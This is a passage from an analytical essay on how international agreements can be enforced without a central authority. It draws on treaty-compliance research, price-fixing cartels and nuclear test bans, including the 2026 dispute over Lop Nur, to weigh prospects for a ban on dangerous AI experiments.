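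States seem to keep most of the treaties they sign, even though they rarely punish one another for breaches. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that treaties are less fragile than these models suggest. They admit that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, but they think it more useful to assume that states tend to comply. Once a treaty is in force, officials normally obey it without recalculating the national interest each time, and anyone in the government who wants to break it has to persuade the others.

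Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. They happen because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the money and experts to carry it out, or change takes time. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use, so they recommend settling disputes, giving technical help and making behaviour more visible. They compare treaties to speed limits, a system that survives even though American police generally ignore drivers who are ten miles an hour over.

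Their best example from arms control is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. This one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States pressed the issue for years and linked it to progress on other agreements, but kept the treaty in force, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Under the strategy in the two-state example, the treaty would have collapsed as soon as the radar was discovered. The Americans could be patient because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence of the whole country.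 They would have less time to deal with a secret project close to superintelligence.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think that high compliance may show only that most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may be playing easier music. States likewise choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everybody to break.

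They argue that the key factor is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. A punishment lasting two periods can deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even a permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

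The record of arms control mostly fits this pattern. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties made real cuts, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these count as deep, because the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required much more. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, and the American and Italian navies also built ships over the limits.

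Chayes and Chayes partly answered this criticism before it was made. A treaty can start out loose and become stricter as the parties gain experience and trust, so a shallow treaty may be a first step. Downs and colleagues reply, in effect, that punishments then have to get stronger too, as they did in world trade. When governments agreed to remove more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a guilty country to block retaliation.

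Both sides cite oil tankers. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored it because nobody could see what they did. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. It also helped that detaining a ship cost the port very little, so nobody had to organise a coalition to pay for it.

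States could easily comply with an AI compute threshold far above anyone's current plans. Their compliance would reveal very little about whether they would keep a ban on automating AI research, which would stop companies from doing something they are already doing. A secret project to build superintelligence would be a deliberate violation, so technical assistance wouldn't fix it. But the criticism doesn't imply that enforcement needs a ruler. Downs and colleagues say that strong enforcement can be decentralised, and they suspect that the most effective schemes are.

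### When inspection helps the enemy

States usually don't agree to arms control, even though inspections could provide the quick detection that helps enforce it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation, using a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The first state can stay closed, so that its rival has to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help the rival in a war, because an inspector looking for forbidden weapons in a military base also learns how to attack the base.

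A deal therefore needs enough openness for the rival to catch cheating and so deter it, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces using what it learns. For some weapons and some countries, proving compliance takes more openness than is safe, so no deal is possible.

One surprising result is that if openness carried no military risk, the two states could always make a deal, no matter how tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a state would notice its rival's cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would therefore leave it no worse off if the rival cheated, and would save both states the cost of an arms race if neither did. This is consistent with the calculation about irreversible prizes, because a state that can't stop its rival from winning a race will be in trouble with or without a treaty. But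 it must avoid a treaty that makes it slower to notice cheating or respond.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor with its own satellites and other national technical means.

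The theory fits these cases well, but it assumes that monitors can miss cheating and never raise false alarms. It therefore omits another benefit of more openness, which is clearing up false alarms.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work or close to other secrets. Several of these conditions apply to AI. A data centre does lawful and forbidden work on the same chips, and it may also hold a company's most valuable models or a government's military programs. But some data centres are very large, and private companies own most of the largest ones in the United States. The trade-off would be much less severe if inspectors could establish how much computing a site had done without learning what it was for.

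### Models of an AI agreement

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply these ideas to the race to build artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. People who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0.

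Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of these payoffs. The payoff when both sides race falls from 2 to 1, because haste increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war and loss of control. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a slight lead may not give a decisive advantage, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, however, a country still loses nothing by racing. If the other holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not, and if the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With a small penalty for racing alone, a country would do better to hold back, but only if it expected the other to do so too. They want international agreements with strong enforcement, though they note that few concrete proposals for it exist. Game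 theorists call a game with such a penalty a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt their partners. Verification is especially valuable in such a game because players prefer to cooperate if they are confident that the others will.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of devices that could monitor or restrict AI chips, work out how large a lead an agreement can tolerate. They give the agreement a value of 1. Winning the race is worth W, losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and *c* is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe. If *w* is the first cheat's chance of winning the race when there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as

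W × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1.

In the example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so *w* must stay below 0.74 for the agreement to hold. If the rivals detect the cheating quickly and start racing themselves, *w* will be close to 0.5, well below the limit. A cheat that can build a large lead before they respond may well push *w* above 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 0.56, so even a small head start could break the agreement.

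Under the inequality, whether a state should cheat also depends on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. When winning is worth 1.5, a state that puts the chance of catastrophe above one in three should not cheat, even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat to extinction, which makes gambling on a race somewhat more attractive than the model implies.

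The same model can describe a country deciding whether to sign. A country that is far ahead has a better chance of winning outside the agreement, so it will be harder to persuade. The country behind may have to offer it concessions. This could be a reason to negotiate while neither the United States nor China is far ahead.

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only monitor AI chips with agreements under which the chips themselves block forbidden experiments. Blocking prevents a breach instead of just reporting it, but if one state finds a way around the restriction, its rivals' chips are still locked and it may gain a large lead. Under an agreement that only monitors, the rivals can respond at once because they still control their own chips. But if that agreement collapses, every member can immediately use its chips for the banned experiments.

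## How do price-fixing cartels deal with cheats?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices or cutting output. Its members have to enforce the agreement themselves. Price-fixing is illegal in most rich countries, so a firm can't sue a partner for cheating. Even where cartels used to be legal, their members generally assumed that no court would enforce the agreement.

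Each member can also gain by cheating. Suppose a chemical costs $1 a kilogram to make and the members have agreed to sell it for $2. A firm that secretly sells to a rival's customer at $1.90 makes 90 cents on every extra kilogram. If every member does this, the price falls towards $1 and they all lose. Cartels therefore face much the same problem as a coalition without a single controller. There have been enough cartels for economists to compare how long they lasted and why they ended.

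### Telling a cheat from bad luck

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats secret price cuts as a cartel's central problem and argues that enforcement consists basically of detecting them. Once the other members learn of a price cut, they match it, and the cheat stops winning customers. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to set its price only a little above the competitive level, so that its members have less to gain by undercutting it. Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in treaties, where weak enforcement goes with modest promises.

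If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that gives discounts to *n* customers gets caught with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 customers and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. A cheat will therefore prefer to offer discounts to a few large customers. The same calculation applies to any secret that many people have to share, but it assumes that leaks are independent. That is doubtful for the staff of a secret government laboratory, who all work under the same security rules.

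If news of a secret price cut doesn't leak, a firm knows only that some of its customers have moved to a rival, which also happens by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing dice with someone who may be cheating. If a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20, that is weak evidence of cheating, because luck alone produces a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. Losing 40 rounds out of 100 is stronger evidence, since it happens by luck about one time in fifty, and losing 400 out of 1,000 practically never does. Playing more rounds gives the player better evidence, but a cheating opponent keeps winning in the meantime.

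Cheating is easier to spot when there are more customers, because chance has a smaller proportional effect on sales. Stigler worked out an example with two sellers whose customers normally return nine times out of ten. With 20 customers, one seller could increase its sales by 9.5 per cent through secret discounts before the other became suspicious. With 400 customers, it could gain only 2.1 per cent.

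### Price wars when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel could survive when its members can't tell whether one of them is cheating. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a member produces too much, but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restart the cartel.

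A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. Suppose it earns 3 points a week while the cartel is working and 1 point a week during a price war, which lasts ten weeks. Even if no firm overproduces, weak demand has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting a war each week the cartel is working. The cartel then works for 40 weeks at a time on average, and the firm earns 2.6 points a week over the long run. Ignoring any discount for the future, a war costs the firm 10 × (2.6 − 1) = 16 points. If overproducing for a week raises the chance of a war to 12.5 per cent, the extra risk costs the firm an average of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 points, so it will keep its promise if overproducing would gain it only 1.5 points.

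In this model, no firm ever cheats and all the firms know it, but they still have price wars. When the price falls, they can work out that demand must have been weak. They start a price war anyway because, without that punishment, firms could overproduce without risk, and one of them would. In the example, the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars.

Firms can tolerate that, but an AI coalition probably couldn't, because if its members responded to false alarms in the same way, they would all be free to run the banned experiments for ten weeks about once a year.

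### The railroad cartel

Green and Porter thought their model fitted the American railroads of the 1880s. Several northern railroads had formed the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel that fixed freight rates, including those for carrying grain from Chicago to the east coast. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between cooperating and competing. It rejected the alternative that rates had changed only because demand and costs had changed. It estimated that there was about one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks, which is close to the figures in the example above.

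*Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the railroad cartel, allowing for secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. But the railroads also competed with boats on the Great Lakes and canals, so suspicion among the members may not have set off every fall in rates.

It is harder to say whether the price wars kept the railroad cartel going or were a sign that it was failing. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) consider it the least stable of the cartels they compared. Agreements among the northern railroads generally lasted two to five years before secret cheating or new competitors ended them. Members of the successful cartels usually found cheaper ways than price wars to deal with violations. In the American sugar industry, for example, a firm accused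 of cheating could defend itself before the trade association. The other firms usually ignored a violation or matched it without abandoning the whole agreement.

The railroads' failures are also a common explanation for why the United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, in 1887. The Commission could use government power to do what the railroads had failed to do by agreement. If that explanation is right, it supports the case for a central authority. However, countries have no government above them that could create one, as the railroads did.

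### How long do cartels last?

Most studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed found that cartels lasted between four and ten years on average, though some never really got started and one lasted a century. Roughly half lasted less than five years, and between 12 and 37 per cent, depending on the study, lasted ten years or more.

Cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's argument might lead one to expect. In case studies of 19 industries, it ended fewer than a tenth of the agreements. New competitors broke up more than a third, and members' failure to agree on prices or market shares broke up about a quarter. The world wars and legal action accounted for most of the rest. Broader surveys attribute between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement", without separating the two.

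Cartel members often disagree because conditions have changed. When demand falls or one firm finds a cheaper process, the old quotas no longer suit everybody, and the members have to bargain again. Members of an AI ban would face this problem every time they had to lower the compute threshold, and they could disagree over the new number even if nobody had broken the old one.

A cartel's high prices attract new competitors. Like states that have not joined a treaty, these companies have promised nothing. In the early 1990s, a group of companies was fixing the price of vitamin B6 when Chinese producers increased their share of the world market from 3 to 48 per cent in two years. The members decided that the agreement was no longer viable. Many cartels try to keep newcomers out by refusing to license technology or by starting price wars against them. Similarly, the nuclear powers have tried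 to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studies 81 international cartels, including the vitamin B6 cartel, that American or European authorities have convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Legal action ended almost 80 per cent of them. Cheating was the main reason that only six of them broke down, although members cheated in many of the others too.

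These figures probably understate how often members betrayed one another. Authorities offer amnesty to the first firm that confesses, so a dissatisfied member can end a cartel that is no longer profitable by reporting it. While under investigation for price-fixing in vitamins, the French company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer, Monsanto, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

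All of these numbers come from known cartels. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities discover at only 10 to 33 per cent. The missing cartels could raise or lower the averages, because very successful cartels and those that collapse after a few months may both stay hidden. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that their average is too high because they have missed short-lived cartels. The evidence shows that firms can cooperate for years without a single controller, but it doesn't show how often they succeed when they try.

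### What the citric acid makers did

From about July 1991 to June 1995, the leading makers of citric acid, a common food additive, ran a cartel. Senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", decided the broad terms, and lower-level executives, "the sherpas", managed it from day to day. The firms told one another their sales every month and compared totals at the end of the year. According to Levenstein and Suslow, a firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had fallen short.

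Suppose one firm sells 1,000 tonnes too much and another sells 1,000 tonnes too little. The next year, the first buys 1,000 tonnes from the second at the cartel's price. It gives up roughly the profit it would have made by producing those tonnes itself, and the second firm gets back the profit it missed.

This rule has two advantages over a price war. The firms don't need to decide whether the one that sold too much cheated or was lucky, because it has to buy the same amount either way. The firm that lost sales also gains from enforcing the rule, whereas in the earlier embargo example each state hoped the others would pay for the punishment.

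The scheme depends on honest sales figures. Some European cartels had their members report to Fides, a Swiss company, which added up the figures and sent back only the totals. A firm could then work out its own share of the market without seeing its rivals' figures. Fides had no power over the firms. An AI coalition could similarly have an inspectorate that collected confidential information from each member and told the others only what they needed to know.

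Compensation generally seems to work well. About a third of the 81 convicted cartels had a compensation scheme, and Levenstein and Suslow found that these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not be the cause, because members probably retaliate most when an agreement is already in trouble. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that regular price wars show that a cartel is working.

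The citric acid makers' arrangements did not protect them from their own employees. A whistleblower prompted the investigation that exposed the cartel.

### OPEC and De Beers

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, or OPEC, is the best-known cartel whose members are states. Since 1982 it has assigned its members production quotas, which they have mostly ignored. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan, 2014) found that OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. Its nine principal members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 per cent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which is more than Libya's entire output in 2009.

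OPEC might have set its quotas low because it expected some cheating, so Colgan also looked for other signs of restraint. Countries' oil production grew at almost the same rate in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before. Members also didn't produce significantly less than non-members after Colgan allowed for other differences between them. Colgan concludes that OPEC sets easy goals and fails to meet even those, and that its members value it mainly for prestige. Many economists still regard OPEC as an imperfect cartel, and Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia probably has some power over the market by itself.

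OPEC has had good verification but hardly any enforcement. Colgan could measure the members' overproduction with monthly figures from a US government agency, and the members could presumably do the same. They knew about the cheating and did little to stop it.

Members can also leave. The United Arab Emirates announced on 28 April 2026 that it was quitting OPEC and OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, and it was out by 1 May. According to *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026), the decision followed years of growing tension. US government data suggested that OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35 to 31 per cent as a result (Times of Oman, *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026).

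The wider group survived the UAE's departure. Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) judged it surprisingly capable of acting three months later, although its members were still arguing about quotas. In November, seven OPEC+ countries kept their production targets unchanged for December. Most of the Gulf members were producing less than their targets allowed, but the war in Iran was disrupting their exports (EconoTimes, *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels*, 2026). This makes 2026 a poor test of whether they would obey quotas they were able to exceed. Colgan found that in earlier years, too, members that stayed within their quotas had often suffered a strike or an accident.

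Members of the diamond cartel led by De Beers, a South African company, instead sold their diamonds through a single channel, so they had no separate prices to cut in secret. Levenstein and Suslow count a hundred years from when the cartel formed to when it first broke down. The leading firm's share of the market fell only from nearly 100 per cent in 1880 to 80 per cent in 1994.

A shared sales office is the closest thing in business to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, because it takes over the activity that members would be tempted to cheat on. Seven of the 19 industries in the case studies had such an office at some point, and most of those seven were among the more successful. But American export cartels with a common sales agency had a median life of about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many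 of the cartels whose members shipped separately weren't fixing prices and so had nothing to cheat on.

De Beers was also far larger than its partners, and diamonds come from a limited number of mines. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a single supplier of advanced chips or computing power, which could refuse to supply banned projects. States would have to trust whoever ran it, and they would still have to stop anyone from setting up a rival supplier.

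### Where the comparison with arms bans fails

A cartel can survive a lot of cheating because the damage is reversible. The citric acid maker that sold too much could make up for it the next year. A state that has secretly built a superintelligence can't hand back its advantage, and may not want to negotiate with anyone. The figures on how long cartels last are therefore too encouraging as a guide to AI. They include periods when members cheated a little, but a ban on dangerous experiments might not survive a single successful violation.

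In Green and Porter's model, a price war hurts every firm because the members can't single out the one they suspect. A coalition of states can target the country it suspects, for example by refusing to sell it chips. The exporters would lose some business, but the other members wouldn't have to abandon the ban. This should make the threat more credible, at least against a weak state. A strong state can retaliate with trade restrictions or weapons, which a firm in a cartel can't do.

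A ban could also get more help from outsiders than a cartel does. Customers, prosecutors and new competitors all want a cartel to collapse, so its members have to hide their meetings and records. Most countries will never build the most advanced AI, so they have reason to help a ban succeed if they believe the danger is real. The coalition's inspectors could work openly. It could also offer protection and rewards to scientists who report a secret project, a method that has worked very well against cartels. The ban would still have opponents, including companies and governments that expect to profit from the forbidden work.

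## Have the bans on nuclear tests held?

Nuclear test bans are the closest precedent for a ban on AI experiments, because they also forbid states from carrying out a kind of experiment. Three treaties restrict testing, and none has a body that can force a state to comply. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). It is less clear how much of that decline the treaties caused.

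### The 1963 ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *30 years later*, an article for a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, Hall (2026) traces the treaty to protests over the damage testing did to health and the environment.

The three governments had also discussed banning underground tests but could not agree on inspections. The instruments of the time could not easily distinguish a small underground blast from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between openness and security. The governments avoided it by banning only the tests they could detect from outside.

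The treaty therefore has no inspectorate, and its members rely on their own monitoring technology. Wind carries radioactive debris from an atmospheric test across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters. Satellites detect the flash, and underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea.

As far as anyone knows, the three original members never deliberately broke the ban, though some of their underground tests leaked radioactive material. The most serious suspected violation came on 22 September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the air, over the ocean south of Africa. Many people suspected Israel, perhaps with help from South Africa, and both countries had joined the treaty. A White House panel thought the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence officials thought it was. No state punished anyone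 over the incident.

The superpowers could comply easily because they could move their tests underground. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), an account by a participant in later talks, notes that intensive testing continued there. The United States carried out roughly two-thirds of its tests after signing. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow treaty, and its good record is weak evidence of how well states would comply with a demanding one.

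The treaty also did not stop countries that stayed out of it. China, which refused to sign, exploded its first bomb 14 months later. According to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), about half of China's 45 tests were in the atmosphere. The last of those was in 1980. France also stayed out and tested above the Pacific until 1974. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which in 1973 told it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and continued for two more summers, then moved its tests underground amid protests and boycotts. The court could rule on the dispute, which no member of the treaty could do, but it could not make France obey.

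### The 1974 threshold and the argument over cheating

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

This limit, too, did little to restrict either side. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. The treaty did not take effect until 1976, so both countries had nearly two years to test bigger warheads first. Over the next 14 years the United States conducted about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

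Seismic stations anywhere in the world could easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. The argument was about measuring its size. Analysts first work out the magnitude of the shock waves and then convert it into an explosive yield, *q*, in kilotons, using the formula

magnitude = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction.

*A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The Americans had taken their values mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. The Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

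Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 0.75 and the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.4 to the magnitude. Without a correction, the formula overstates every yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 510. If analysts subtract only half of the 0.4, the test still looks like one of about 280.

The US government made roughly this mistake. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted the need for a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact, and the treaty as a warning against signing agreements before securing strict verification. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields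 of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account for the geology. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine found that all of them fell within the scatter expected from legal tests.

Random error was a separate problem, and officials exaggerated it. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300. They suggested that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to be within the limit. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less is only one in 40, and the chance of this happening twice in a row is about one in 1,600. The error is just as likely to make the test look larger than 600 kilotons. Like Stigler's secret price-cutters,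 a cheat can't rely on such luck for long. More tests don't reveal a wrong correction for geology, however, because it pushes every measurement in the same direction.

Reagan's government wanted to replace distant seismographs with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians bury a cable about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. How fast the cable shortens shows the bomb's yield. The host must announce the test and let foreigners drill a hole beside the bomb, so CORRTEX can't be used to find secret tests.

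In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each superpower let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismographs far away put it at the planned 140. The State Department said the test had complied, and the Soviets did not object. The result gave the Americans reason to accept that a reading slightly above the limit was within the margin of error.

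The experiment still helped to end the dispute. The two governments exchanged data on past tests, agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) says they had never before agreed to share such data. Seismologists could have used the data in 1976 to resolve the questions about geology. But the treaty provided for the exchange only after ratification, which the United States delayed partly because it said it couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately.

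Van der Vink and Paine think this was largely deliberate. The agencies that judged whether Washington could verify a test ban also opposed one, and doubts about verification gave them a respectable reason to delay. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a ban and had put its own seismographs around the Soviet test site, so their account isn't neutral. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the charges. In a coalition without a single controller, each member interprets the evidence for itself, and some will have reasons to want the agreement to fail.

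### The 1996 ban and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. It has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) from the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty and runs its monitoring. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 named states it requires. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory.

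The monitoring network works anyway. It will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 are certified, and it uses four kinds of sensor:

- Seismic stations, about half of the total, record shock waves in the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations pick up sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

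Seismic, underwater sound and infrasound sensors can locate an explosion within hours, but proving that it was nuclear usually requires detecting radioactive material. About two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006, a station in Canada detected traces of xenon gas. The network found none after North Korea's second test in 2009.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the data and its own analysis to the member states. Small countries therefore get evidence that only the superpowers could once collect. The treaty leaves the final judgment about any event, including whether a state has cheated, to its members rather than the centre's staff (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*).

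Members cannot yet use the ban's most intrusive tool, an inspection of a suspected site, because inspections are available only after the treaty enters into force, and a handful of states have prevented that by not ratifying it. If the treaty were in force, a member could request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 states on an executive council would have to approve it. Inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

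Only three countries have declared nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them had signed it.

| Country | Declared tests | Treaty status at the time and now |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11 and 13 May 1998 | Has not signed |
| Pakistan | 28 and 30 May 1998 | Has not signed |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006; 25 May 2009; 12 February 2013; 6 January and 9 September 2016; 3 September 2017 | Has not signed |

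That makes ten tests, counting explosions on the same day as one. India and Pakistan soon announced that they would stop, and neither has tested since. North Korea kept testing for 11 years despite sanctions.

Even now, signatories are legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that any nuclear test would do so. No signatory has openly tested, but whether one has tested in secret is now in dispute.

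### What happened at Lop Nur?

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

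The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. Eleven days later, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from around Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion.

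In a second statement on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had in fact recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not say confidently what had caused them. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion. Osugi places them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. However, the signals were so weak that the true locations are uncertain.

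The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR also examined the signal. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground. An earthquake, in which rock slides sideways, usually produces stronger shear waves. This signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

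Much depends on whether China muffled the blast. If a bomb goes off in close contact with rock, much of the shock passes into the ground. Setting off the same bomb in the middle of a large cavity, a technique called decoupling, produces much weaker waves. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in salt had once made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock the factor would be about 20 to 40.

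NORSAR put the event at 3 to 15 tonnes if it was an unmuffled explosion. A muffled bomb could therefore have been 60 to 600 tonnes in hard rock, or 210 to about 1,050 tonnes in salt. Experts disagree about which range applies. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to muffling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang says China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock.

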